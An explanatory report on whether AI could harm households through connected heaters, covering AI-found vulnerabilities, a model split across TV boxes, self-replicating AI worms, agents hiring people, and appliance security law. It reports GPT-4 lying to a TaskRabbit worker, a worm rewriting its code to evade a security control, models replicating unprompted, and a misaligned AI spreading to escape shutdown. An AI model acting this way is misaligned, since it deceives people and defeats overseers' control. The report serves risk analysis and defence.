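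Suppose a maker has 10,000 safe pieces of code and 100 flawed ones. At those rates, the model would find 79 of the flaws and the conventional tool would find 29, with about 50 false alarms each. An engineer could check that many alerts in a week or two. But the 21 flaws the model missed would still be in the product, and an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw to break in.

AI has already helped fix a lot of shared code. *TitanCA* (Zhang, 2026) describes a project in Singapore that examined code from more than 127,000 open-source repositories and identified 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which now have fixes. These fixes can protect many products at once because device makers build on open-source code, but a particular heater benefits only if its maker adopts the corrected version.

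Makers can examine their cloud services in the same way. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A similar check would probably be worth the money for a heater maker, because so many homes depend on one cloud.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". The project that maintains Linux, the operating system inside many routers and cameras, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely.

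One reason is that a defender has to avoid breaking things. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad fix can harm the device's users, as when an update shut down Nest customers' thermostats. Lbath and colleagues found less evidence on how well AI performs at patching than at any other part of this work. The risk of breaking things is a much smaller problem before a heater goes on sale, because the maker can let an AI agent attack a prototype as aggressively as it likes and will lose only that prototype if the agent destroys it, as Claude destroyed the controller.

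Once smart heaters are in people's homes, fixing a flaw in them means updating each one. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody to write the update, but an attacker can still use AI to search the old firmware for flaws.

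## Could an AI model run on household devices and spread between them?

A heater has far too little memory to run a language model, so an AI system could control a heater but could not run on it. Cheap TV boxes have more memory. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, ran a fairly capable model across 15 of them. In other tests, AI models have spread from one computer to the next without human help, but only onto computers that researchers had deliberately left insecure.

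### How much memory a model needs

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A device that runs the model needs them in its working memory, or it will be extremely slow. If a model has $N$ parameters and each takes up $b$ bits, they occupy

$$M = \frac{N\,b}{8}$$

bytes, because there are eight bits in a byte. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per parameter, and other people often round the parameters to 4 bits to fit a model on a smaller machine, which makes it slightly less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes (GB).

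The same formula gives the largest model that could fit on a device if nothing else used the memory:

| Device | Working memory | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi module in the infrared heater | 36 kilobytes | 72,000 parameters |
| Roomier Wi-Fi module | 400 kilobytes | 800,000 parameters |
| TV box or small home computer | 4 GB | 8 billion parameters |
| Laptop | 16 GB | 32 billion parameters |
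| Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor | 80 GB | 160 billion parameters |

The real limits are lower, because the operating system and the text the model is working on also need memory. Saxton, who tried a small model on the computer that runs his lights, also had a four-billion-parameter version ready. His software estimated that this version would need 3.6 GB, compared with the 2 GB the formula gives, and the 4 GB board had only 3 GB free. The one-billion-parameter version, a 768 MB file, did fit and generated about 13 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) a second.

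That file is nearly 2,000 times the size of the larger Wi-Fi module's working memory and nearly 200 times the size of its storage. Splitting the 26-billion-parameter model among such modules would take 32,500 of them and leave no memory for the firmware that runs the heating. A model that controls a heater therefore has to run somewhere else. Within the home, it could run on a laptop, a TV box or the small computer that manages the smart home.

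### A model spread over 15 TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, so none could hold the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, explains that each box handled two layers and passed its result to the next box. The last box produced a token, and the process started again for the next token. The model's full name, Gemma4-26B-A4B, indicates that it uses only about four billion of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory.

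The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, take

$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.39} \approx 2{,}560 \text{ seconds},$$

which is about 43 minutes. An AI agent that has to work out how to break into an unfamiliar device might easily write 50,000 tokens, and this would take a day and a half.

Even this speed would be enough to operate a heater, because a 50-token command would take about two minutes to write and a room takes hours to overheat.

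The researchers split the model and installed it on the boxes, so this test is evidence about the hardware, not about self-replication. They also kept all 15 boxes on one local network. Hardly any home has 15 TV boxes, and a model spread across many homes would run more slowly. If the longer distance added 50 milliseconds to each of the 15 steps (an assumed but reasonable figure), 1,000 tokens would take 55 minutes. The boxes would also have to reach each other through their owners' routers. If someone unplugged one box, the model would stop unless another box held the same two layers.

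量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that two million boxes, about as many as one existing botnet reached, could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second in total. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, however, 133,000 copies would produce only about 52,000. The higher figure may assume that each group of boxes works on several texts at once, so that boxes are not idle while others in the group are working.

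Either way, this is a modest amount of computing power. The researchers compare it to 40 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, which would fit in five ordinary data-centre servers. Someone with enough money could rent these servers. The advantage of using two million hijacked boxes instead is that no company could switch them all off.

### Can a model install a copy by itself?

To spread, a model has to find another device, gain the ability to run programs on it, get a model working there and start the process again. The third step is hard because different processors need different software. People who install models on their own computers can spend hours fixing errors. An ordinary worm avoids most of this trouble because it is a small program that its author has already tested on the intended targets.

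Zhou and Freeman tested this step on its own. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, try to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. 量子位 mentions a Mac, a Jetson Nano (a small board for AI projects) and an RTX 4090 (an expensive graphics card for gaming). This is impressive for such a small model, but it is much easier to run a model on a gaming computer than on a TV box. The model it installed had eight billion parameters, which at 4 bits per parameter would take up all 4 GB of a TV box's memory and leave none for the operating system.

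The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that the first generation completed the set-up task 45% of the time, while the best later generation managed 84%. A worm that kept such notes could get better at handling a common device as it spread, without any change to the model's parameters. The notes would presumably help less on a different kind of device.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the whole process on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one and told it to spread. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four out of five trials and seven in the other. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that stronger models could also complete the process. Models with 30 billion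 parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence.

The researchers had left a remote debugging port open without a password, so the worm didn't have to break in. For this reason, they call their results an upper bound. Some real products have the same weakness, but an attacker can't count on finding it.

The test also doesn't show that the installed model could spread further by itself, as a worm would. GLM-5.2, a capable model, put a weaker one on eight devices. According to 量子位, the weaker model had eight billion parameters. The results for small models suggest that it would have got stuck.

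If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and small self-replicating models to be possible soon after. The forecast is plausible given how fast small models have improved, but it is about a test with the passwords removed. Zhou and Freeman also acknowledge, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

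### The Toronto worm

The Anthropic study left out the break-in, but Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), led from the University of Toronto, had already included it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes the worm they built, which devises a new attack for each machine it targets. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so owners can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, worked this way.

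The team released its worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that represented a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a bad setting or a default password. None had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 GPU.

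In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62% of the network. It infected about three machines a day on average over the week. The total rose at a roughly steady rate at first, then more slowly because the remaining machines were harder to infect. In the longest chains, copies made further copies for seven generations.

The worm gained full control in 44% of its attempts. The other attempts usually failed because the model made an error in the attack code, even when it had identified the right flaw. The worm made up for these failures because another copy could try a different approach on the same machine later, and all the copies shared the passwords they found.

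The team also added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read the published information about these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is a concern for anyone who takes a few weeks to install security updates. However, some of the published information included instructions for the exploit, so in those cases the model didn't have to devise its own.

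Most of the 33 machines could not run the model, because only five represented computers with a graphics processor. An infected machine without one sent its questions to a machine that had one. The less powerful machine can still give the worm access to a new part of the network while the other runs the model. An AI system might use a camera or a router in a similar way, rather than running on the device itself.

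The way the worm was tested weakens the paper's claim that it can sustain itself. During the week-long runs, the researchers' own pool of graphics processors did all the reasoning, because they didn't have enough hardware to give each simulated network its own. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine with a real graphics processor in 22 of 32 attempts. No run combined a week of spreading with reasoning on captured processors, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm faster.

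The simulated "IoT devices" also differed from household appliances. All the virtual machines ran full versions of Linux or Windows, and the worm had to copy its program to each one and install supporting software. A Wi-Fi module with 400 kilobytes of memory couldn't hold that program, even if the language model ran on another machine.

The worm occasionally rewrote its own code to get around a security control, although nobody had told it to. The team had expected it might interfere with software on the machines it controlled, so it had put the barriers that contained the experiment outside those machines.

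### Copies that carry the whole model

The research group Palisade tested a more demanding kind of replication, in which each copy includes the complete model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent one written instruction to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, but it was installing an open-weight model because it has no access to its own parameters. In one run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and let it continue. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and then to India, in two hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke in through a different type of flaw.

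The four servers had powerful data-centre graphics processors, so a TV box could not have taken part. Each target also had a single easy flaw and no other defences. Even so, the chain was unreliable. In related runs with a larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

These abilities have improved quickly. In earlier tests, AISI found that seven leading models were good at obtaining computing power but had trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

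Whether an AI model could spread between household devices depends more on progress in models of a fixed size, because the devices' memory won't grow. Air and colleagues also found some evidence of this kind of progress. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 36% of attempts and never produced a working copy. Its successor, which has the same number of parameters, gained full control in 81% of attempts and produced a working copy in 13% (four of 31).

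### How fast could such a worm grow?

A worm grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If a copy makes $k$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of new copies is

$$R = k\,p,$$

and the worm dies out if $R$ stays below one. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, a copy would need more than three attempts. At 6%, it would need 17.

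These rates come from tests in which every target was vulnerable. If only one device in a hundred had a usable flaw, the 33% rate would fall to 0.33%, and a copy would need about 300 attempts. Most of those could be quick if the worm first used a simple scanning program, as Mirai did, to rule out devices with no obvious way in. It would then need the language model only for the promising ones.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. Starting from one device, the worm would pass a million after 20 doublings, which would take 60 days if each doubling takes three days and 100 days if each takes five. Growth would slow well before the worm ran out of vulnerable devices, because it would keep finding devices it had already infected.

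The speed of the TV boxes gives a rough check on that estimate. Suppose an attempt takes 50,000 tokens and one in three succeeds. At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of boxes would capture a new device every four and a half days on average. But the 26-billion-parameter model needs 15 boxes, so a second complete copy could take over two months. The worm could spread much faster by saving the exploit that worked on the first box and reusing it on identical boxes, which requires hardly any reasoning.

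By then it would behave much like an ordinary worm, and critics ask why anyone would bother with the AI.

### The dispute over AI worms

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the Anthropic study. In comments that Nolan quotes, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the targets had no passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so a warning about open-weight models suits its business.

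Kurtzer is right that the study doesn't demonstrate a worm that could spread through real homes. But the missing passwords are a less serious problem than he suggests, because other studies have tested whether AI can break into computers. The Toronto and Palisade agents had to find and exploit flaws, and GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a simulated company network that had no planted way in. The main uncertainty is whether a model small enough to run on cheap hardware can do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra runs in data centres, and the models in the Toronto and Palisade studies needed at least one data-centre graphics processor.

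All three studies measure what a model can do when somebody tells it to replicate. That is enough to judge the risk from a malicious person, but it doesn't show whether a model would try to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a suitable group of computers. Those models were also in an artificial situation, but the result makes it harder to assume that a model would try to replicate only if somebody told it to.

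Another objection, that copying a model would attract attention, applies mainly to the largest models. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. But an eight-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up only 4 GB, which a streaming box downloads in an evening, and a home has no security team to notice the transfer.

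A worm might not need to send the model from one victim to the next. Some agents in the Palisade tests downloaded it from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested this. To help stop such a worm, Hugging Face could block the file or look for unusual download patterns. Alternatively, malware could use a model already on the device. Import AI (2025) describes an experiment in which malware did this, but notes that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

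The hardest objection to answer is that ordinary malware can do the same job with fewer resources. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. The Mirai malware needed only a short list of passwords to break into devices. A criminal who wants AI to find new exploits can run the model on a rented server and send the finished exploit to a million devices. Running the model on the devices themselves would make the malware slower, larger and easier to notice.

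Guan and colleagues reply that an AI worm costs its operator nothing once it runs on hijacked computers, and that it can switch to another flaw when owners patch the first. They also mention a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude for 80–90% of the work. Anthropic could block those attackers' accounts, but a worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' machines has no such access to lose.

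These benefits don't seem worth the trouble for most criminals. Computing costs little compared with what a successful attack can earn, and an operator usually wants to stay in control of the malware. Someone who only wants to cause destruction may care less about control. So might a misaligned AI, which would have no legitimate place to run if its developer tried to shut it down. TV boxes would still be a poor choice for the AI while it could rent or steal a few servers. They would become attractive only if data centre companies got good at finding and removing such a model.

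### What experts think a worm could cost

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, tried to quantify part of this risk in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Their report covers worms that people create with the help of AI and that destroy or encrypt data. Such a worm does not have to carry the AI with it as it spreads.

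The survey was small, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They were cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Respondents estimated the probability that at least one such worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. They also considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write a top-quality exploit within three months. Such an exploit works on widely used software, needs no action from the victim and gives the attacker extensive control.

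In that scenario, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled to 15%. These increases imply starting estimates of about 12% and 5%, respectively. Only NotPetya, in 2017, has plausibly caused damage on that scale, and Halstead and Righetti put its cost at around $10 billion.

With so few respondents, the gap between 41% and 15% could easily come from who happened to take part. The rise within each group is more informative, because it indicates that both groups think needing an exploit is the main thing that stops more people from releasing destructive worms. If they are right, AI could make worms much more dangerous even if no model ever runs on a TV box.

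Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos can write exploits far better than models could during the survey.

The survey's estimates cover money and data, not injuries, so they don't show how many people might be harmed through their appliances. A worm that wiped office computers across a country could still kill people, for example by disrupting hospitals.

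### From the TV box to the heater

An attacker who wants to reach the heater can use a TV box because the box is already inside the home network. The router stops strangers from contacting the heater but usually lets devices in the same home communicate. Malware on the box could look for appliances that accept local commands and try to control them, although many would still require a key.

Ordinary malware can handle only the device brands its author prepared it for. A language model might figure out how an unfamiliar heater works by itself, which Zhou and Freeman name as an advantage over malware without AI. But a model small enough to run on one device may not be capable enough. A model as error-prone as Saxton's, which tried to switch on a light that wasn't on its list, would probably fail to get past a heater that requires a key.

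It would be simpler to leave the model in a data centre and have the box pass on its commands, as the weaker machines did in the Toronto worm. The attacker could then run the best available model at full speed, and the box would need room only for a small program. This wouldn't require better small models, and the heater's owner would see no difference.

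## Could an AI system hire people to do the physical work?

An AI agent that can't get past a heater's controls could pay somebody to visit the house instead. Agents have hired painters, a contractor and shop staff. But a company gave those agents money and accounts, and its own people handled the steps that need a legal identity. There seems to be no documented case of an AI system hiring someone to cause physical harm.

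### The argument about an AI without a body

An AI system can get physical work done without a body by hiring people. People do physical work every day for strangers who message and pay them. An AI can write the messages, and it can make the payments if it has access to an account.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in a 2008 book chapter. He imagined an AI that finds one person online and gets them to mix the contents of a few vials by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. He repeated the idea in 2022, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Contra EY*, where the helper is someone "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can do).

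*Memetic Judo #2* suggests that an AI could get the money to pay people through theft, fraud or ordinary remote work such as programming or customer service. Some helpers might not know their employer is an AI, or might think it is on their side. Others might be blackmailed, or might already want to do harm. The post assumes an AI that at least matches human experts in writing, psychology, law and most other non-physical skills, so its argument may not apply to a weaker system.

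*Contra EY* objects that such an AI would still depend on "imperfect human hands", because new technology takes years of trial and error and people would have to carry out every trial. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The post predicts that an AI would need human labour for at least 30 years. It also quotes a commenter who points out that even highly automated factories rely on people to load materials and adjust the machines. Relying on so many people would make the plan slow, and those people would make mistakes and notice suspicious activity.

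This is a good objection to a plan that needs new inventions, but it is much weaker for a single house. Tradespeople replace heaters every day, and the job takes an hour or two. *Contra EY* also argues that people can already carry out the plans that need no new technology. That point does apply here, since a malicious relative could already hire a dishonest handyman.

The number of helpers also affects how likely someone is to raise the alarm. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $q$ of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the probability that nobody does is

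$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each helper has a 10% chance of speaking up ($q$ = 10%, an invented figure), the chance that ten helpers all stay silent is 35%, and for twenty it is 12%. A plan against a whole country would need far more than twenty people, but harming one household might take only one or two. The least reliable part of the calculation is $q$, which could be close to zero for someone whose task looks completely ordinary.

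*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post, argues that a hostile AI would need only ordinary weapons and robots, not exotic inventions. One commenter replies that this scenario fails if people keep control of the dangerous equipment. An AI might get around that defence by hiring a worker, who would bring hands and tools that the AI doesn't control.

### What "the heater hires a contractor" would require

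| Requirement | Where it could come from | Could the heater supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent able to plan the job | A model on a capable computer or in a data centre | No |
| An account for contacting workers | The agent's owner, or a stolen login | No |
| Money | A card, bank account or digital wallet | No |
| An identity that passes checks | A real person or company | No |
| A worker who accepts | A hiring site or a local business | No |
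| Nobody who notices in time | An absent or inattentive household | No |
| A network connection | Almost any device | Perhaps |

To get a contractor to work on the heating in someone else's home, an AI agent would have to choose the work, find a contractor, describe the job convincingly, and agree a price and a date. A person or a device would then have to open the front door. The contractor would see the room and might meet the residents, who would want to know why a stranger had come to change their heating.

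The heater would help very little with hiring people. An intruder who had replaced its firmware might be able to send messages through its Wi-Fi connection, so that they appeared to come from that household. But a model running elsewhere would have to write the messages, and any other internet connection would work nearly as well.

Whether an AI agent could hire someone depends mainly on which accounts it can use. A household assistant with access to email, payments and the front-door lock already has most of what the table lists in normal use, while an intruder who controls only the heater has almost none of it.

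### The TaskRabbit test

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether an early version of the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle.

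The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. ARC had told the model to write out its reasoning, and the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The model then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4, provided the account and operated the web browser for it. OpenAI described the episode in only a few lines, and many readers wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had thought of hiring someone and then done it alone. ARC judged that this version of GPT-4 could not reliably acquire resources or replicate by itself.

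The model came up with the lie itself, though, and the worker believed it. Even so, solving a puzzle on a screen takes a minute and is very different from going to a stranger's house to change the heating.

### Agents that employed people

More recent agents need less help. In Project Vend, a trial that began in spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. People from Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, restocked the shelves. The model lost money, and employees had to correct it when it promised to deliver orders in person.

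Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that the company's agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". They handled small tasks well but had trouble with long-term planning, and none made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in.

By April 2026, Andon Labs had an AI agent, Luna, that was hiring people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a payment card and internet access. Luna's task was to set up a shop and run it at a profit. According to the company's account, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, and also hired a contractor.

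Luna then advertised for shop staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. According to Moneywise, the interviews took place with the camera off, and one of the two workers said he had been wary because of AI scams. So finding people willing to work for an AI doesn't seem to be a major obstacle, at least when the job is legal and a real company pays the wages.

Andon Labs did a lot of the work that Luna couldn't do. Its founders signed the lease, its staff still approve significant purchases, and it is the workers' legal employer. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson has described the company's agents as running businesses with no human decision-makers. This is an exaggeration, given the purchase approvals.

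Luna has also made some basic mistakes. According to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. Good Morning America reported that the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth.

The shop's best-known personnel decision, to fire a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, took months. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Stan reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. An agent this forgetful would have trouble carrying out a secret plan over several months, although Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and newer models may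 do better.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. According to the company's account in Euronews (2026), its AI agent there, Mona, obtained permits, found suppliers and recruited the staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company as saying that Mona's orders included 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

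The baristas caught this mistake because they were in the room and knew how to cook. This example supports the view that an AI working through people will make errors those people can see. But the baristas also knew what the café was trying to do and could tell Mona about the mistake. A contractor who comes for one afternoon knows much less about what the customer wants.

### How many jobs do agents really give people?

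Luna used hiring sites designed for human customers. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets software hire people directly. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that an agent can search for a worker, book them and pay them from its own digital wallet.

In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put the marketplace's sign-ups at more than 776,000. RentAHuman's own page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, mentions $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, but not how many jobs people have finished.

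The best evidence on finished jobs comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* covers all 303 job postings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those had no worker assigned, so only two look like finished work. The postings had room for 12,049 workers, and fewer than 3% of these places were filled, even by the higher of the paper's two conflicting figures.

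One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in two days on the site. All this dates from the site's first few weeks. The site may be busier now, but the sign-ups are not evidence of that.

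It is also unclear how many of the customers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the postings came through channels meant for software. But people can use those channels too, and AI agents can post through the ordinary website, so AI systems could have made more or fewer than 99 of the postings.

Most jobs didn't require the worker to be in a particular place. The paper counts 14 that did, though the percentage it gives works out to 25. One job, posted by an account named "Clawdia", was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact in person. Tasks like these could be innocent or part of something dangerous, and the worker would have little way to know which.

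Mehta and Deshkumar found clear evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their owners wanted. They found no case in which prompt injection had made an agent hire someone, although an agent connected to the site could be vulnerable to it.

### Strangers recruited for sabotage

People have already arranged physical attacks from far away by sending messages and money. Since 2022, European officials have blamed Russian intelligence for a series of fires and other attacks, and in many cases the organisers recruited strangers through Telegram, a messaging app. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Not all of them involved people recruited online.

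In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. Dylan Earl had arranged the attack over Telegram with contacts in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Police arrested him within weeks, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In Poland, a court convicted 14 members of another network in December 2023. Their handlers first gave them small jobs such as putting up leaflets, and later paid them to install cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine.

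The numbers are much larger in Ukraine. By mid-2025, its security service had reported detaining more than 700 people in a little over a year for spying, arson and bomb plots on Russia's behalf. About a quarter were minors.

Nobody can calculate from these figures how often such recruits get caught, because one is the number of people detained and the other, from the think tank, is the number of attacks. Both figures may also leave out sabotage that looks like an accident. Many recruits were amateurs who left a lot of evidence. But the people who hired them were mostly in Russia and out of reach, so arrests did little to deter them, and arresting a worker would do just as little to deter an AI.

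Most of the known recruits understood that they were committing a crime, even if they didn't know who was paying. In July 2024, parcels with hidden incendiary devices caught fire at courier depots in Leipzig and Birmingham. The depot employees, by contrast, didn't know what they were handling, and they had no reason to raise the alarm because moving parcels was their normal job.

This is the most worrying precedent for an AI, but a worker who doesn't know the purpose will do only what looks like normal work. Someone who understands heaters would probably recognise a request to make one dangerous, while someone who doesn't might agree but could easily get the job wrong. The sabotage campaigns mostly avoided this problem by recruiting people willing to break the law. An AI that did the same would have to trust those people not to take the money and disappear.

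### Where the checks are weak

Banks have to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, and transfers leave records that the police can follow. But an agent with access to its owner's account can pay people without passing an identity check of its own. Some digital wallets have weaker checks, and 13 of the 303 RentAHuman postings offered payment in cryptocurrency. A household could reduce the risk by having its bank or payment app ask for approval before the agent pays anyone new.

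Hiring sites can screen the jobs that customers post. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 postings with only one false alarm, but the site had no such screening at the time. The researchers had already read the postings when they wrote the rules, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The researchers were also looking mainly for fraud, and a request for help with somebody's heating would contain none of those signs.

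Licensing offers more protection where the work is most dangerous. In Britain, only engineers on the Gas Safe Register can legally work on gas appliances in people's homes. They are trained to recognise hazards and could lose their livelihood by creating one. Rules for electrical work vary more. Many US states license electricians, but England has no general licence and instead requires certification or official notice for certain jobs. Nobody needs a licence to plug in a portable heater. Even where a licence is required, the customer is usually responsible for checking it, which is little help if the customer is a malicious agent.

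The model itself may refuse to arrange something harmful. In Lichtenberg's account, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to misuse an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. These informal attempts were not a very demanding test. Refusals also depend on the model recognising the harm, which is harder when each request looks innocent by itself. People can also train an open-weight model not to refuse at all.

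The same agent lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once, and recorded purchases that it hadn't made. Mistakes like these can make a harmful plan fail, but they can also cause an accident when the plan is harmless. For example, an agent might switch a faulty heater back on after wrongly recording that an electrician had inspected it.

Courts can't fine or imprison an AI, so they have to hold a person or company responsible for what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a refund, but if courts applied the same reasoning to injuries, anyone who deploys an AI agent would have good reason to limit what it can buy and whom it can hire.

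Liability is much weaker if nobody can identify who deployed the agent, or if the agent used a stolen account. The worker may then be the only person the police can find. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that workers could become unknowing accessories to fraud, and they want hiring sites to disclose whether a customer is an AI. RentAHuman had a label showing this, but it described the customer as human in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from the software channels. The site could correct many of those labels automatically, because its servers record which channel each posting came through. That would miss an agent using the ordinary website, and asking the customer directly may not help, as the TaskRabbit worker found.

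## What security must makers of connected appliances provide?

An AI agent that can't get help from a household assistant or a hired worker has to get past the security the maker built into the appliance. British law requires only that makers avoid shared default passwords, publish a way to report flaws and publish an end date for security updates. The EU will require much more from 11 December 2027. The United States has no general federal security requirement for household appliances. Lawmakers wrote these rules for attacks of any kind, and AI hardly appears in them.

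### The main measures and what each one prevents

If every heater has its own password, someone who learns one password can't use it on the rest. Each heater also needs its own cryptographic key for logging in to the maker's cloud. Otherwise, someone could buy one heater, read the key out of its memory and impersonate any other customer's heater.

Encrypted communication stops people on the network from reading or changing commands. The heater must also check the cloud server's certificate, a digital document that proves who runs the server. A heater that skips this check might set up an encrypted connection to an attacker.

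The maker should also turn off every service the heater doesn't need, because an attacker can't use a flaw in a program that isn't running. The worm in Zhou and Freeman's experiment spread through a debugging port that a careful maker would have closed at the factory.

With secure boot, the chip checks the firmware each time the heater starts and won't run an altered version. This stops an intruder's changes to the firmware from surviving a restart. It doesn't stop malware that stays in working memory, as Mirai did, and a heater may run for months before a restart clears that memory.

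Even a careful maker will miss some flaws, so outsiders need a way to report them. A researcher who writes to customer services and gets no answer may give up, or may publish the flaw before the maker has fixed it.

None of these measures helps against someone who has the owner's password, or against an AI agent that the owner has allowed to control the heater.

### How a heater checks an update

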